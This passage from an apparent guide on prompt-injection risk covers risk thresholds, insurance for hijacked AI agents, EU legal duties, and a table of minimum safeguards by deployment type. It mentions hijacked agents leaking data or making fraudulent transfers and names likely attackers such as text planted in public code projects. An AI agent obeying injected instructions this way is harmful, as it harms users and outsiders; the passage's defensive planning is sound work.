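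Safety regulators often set a stricter limit for people who haven't chosen a risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, has suggested that the highest tolerable risk of death is one in 1,000 a year for workers in dangerous jobs, but one in 10,000 for members of the public. Operators of AI agents could likewise give more weight to harm to outsiders than to their own losses.

### Insurers and regulators

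Insurance works best when customers suffer losses at different times. An attack on a widely used model could hit many policyholders in the same week, and insurers have little history for pricing that risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering a specialist policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected.

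Cyber insurance may pay when a hijacked agent leaks data, but policies often cap payments for fraudulent transfers well below the limits for other losses. Policies also often refer to an employee being deceived, so it can be unclear whether they cover a deceived agent. The owner of a payment agent should settle this with the insurer before relying on the policy, and shouldn't assume that it will cover every loss the model fails to prevent.

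European law requires protection in proportion to risk but doesn't specify an acceptable rate of successful injections. The General Data Protection Regulation requires security appropriate to the risk to the people whose data a company holds, so a company can't justify weak protection just because its own losses would be small. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, those systems will have to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behavior by exploiting weaknesses. The Act lists manipulated inputs among the attacks to guard against but doesn't name prompt injection. A good benchmark score could serve as evidence under either law, but neither makes a particular score sufficient.

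### Minimum arrangements by type of deployment

A deployer usually can't estimate h well, so it is more practical to start from the most likely serious attacker and the worst plausible loss. The table does this for eight common types of deployment. Each arrangement is a minimum and assumes a model with good hierarchy training. Gavish (2026) points out in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company can't solve injection once and move on, so each arrangement also needs review as attacks change.

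| Deployment | Attacker to plan for | Weakest acceptable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Bot that answers questions from public documents, with no private data or tools | Pranksters and hostile users | The trained model alone |
| Research assistant that informs large purchases or hiring | Websites or applicants promoting themselves | A person checks the original sources before deciding |
| Email assistant with access to private mail | Mass mailings and a persistent stranger | The mail server sends only what the user approves, and other software blocks leaks through links and images |
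| Coding agent that uses outside code | Text planted in public projects, and targeted attackers | A sandbox with a short list of permitted websites, no credentials for live systems, and human review before release |
| Customer service agent that issues refunds | Customers who can try many times | The payment system caps refunds per customer and in total |
| Agent that pays large invoices | Targeted attackers and insiders | The agent prepares payments, the bank account pays only approved recipients, and two people confirm any new recipient or changed account number |
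| Agent with private data, built on an open-weight model | Someone with a copy of the model | Controls outside the model that keep losses bearable even if every attack on the model succeeds |
| Agent that could cause deaths or a loss the organization could not survive | A skilled group with ample resources | The model only advises, and an independent safety system limits what anyone acting on the advice can do. Otherwise, no deployment |
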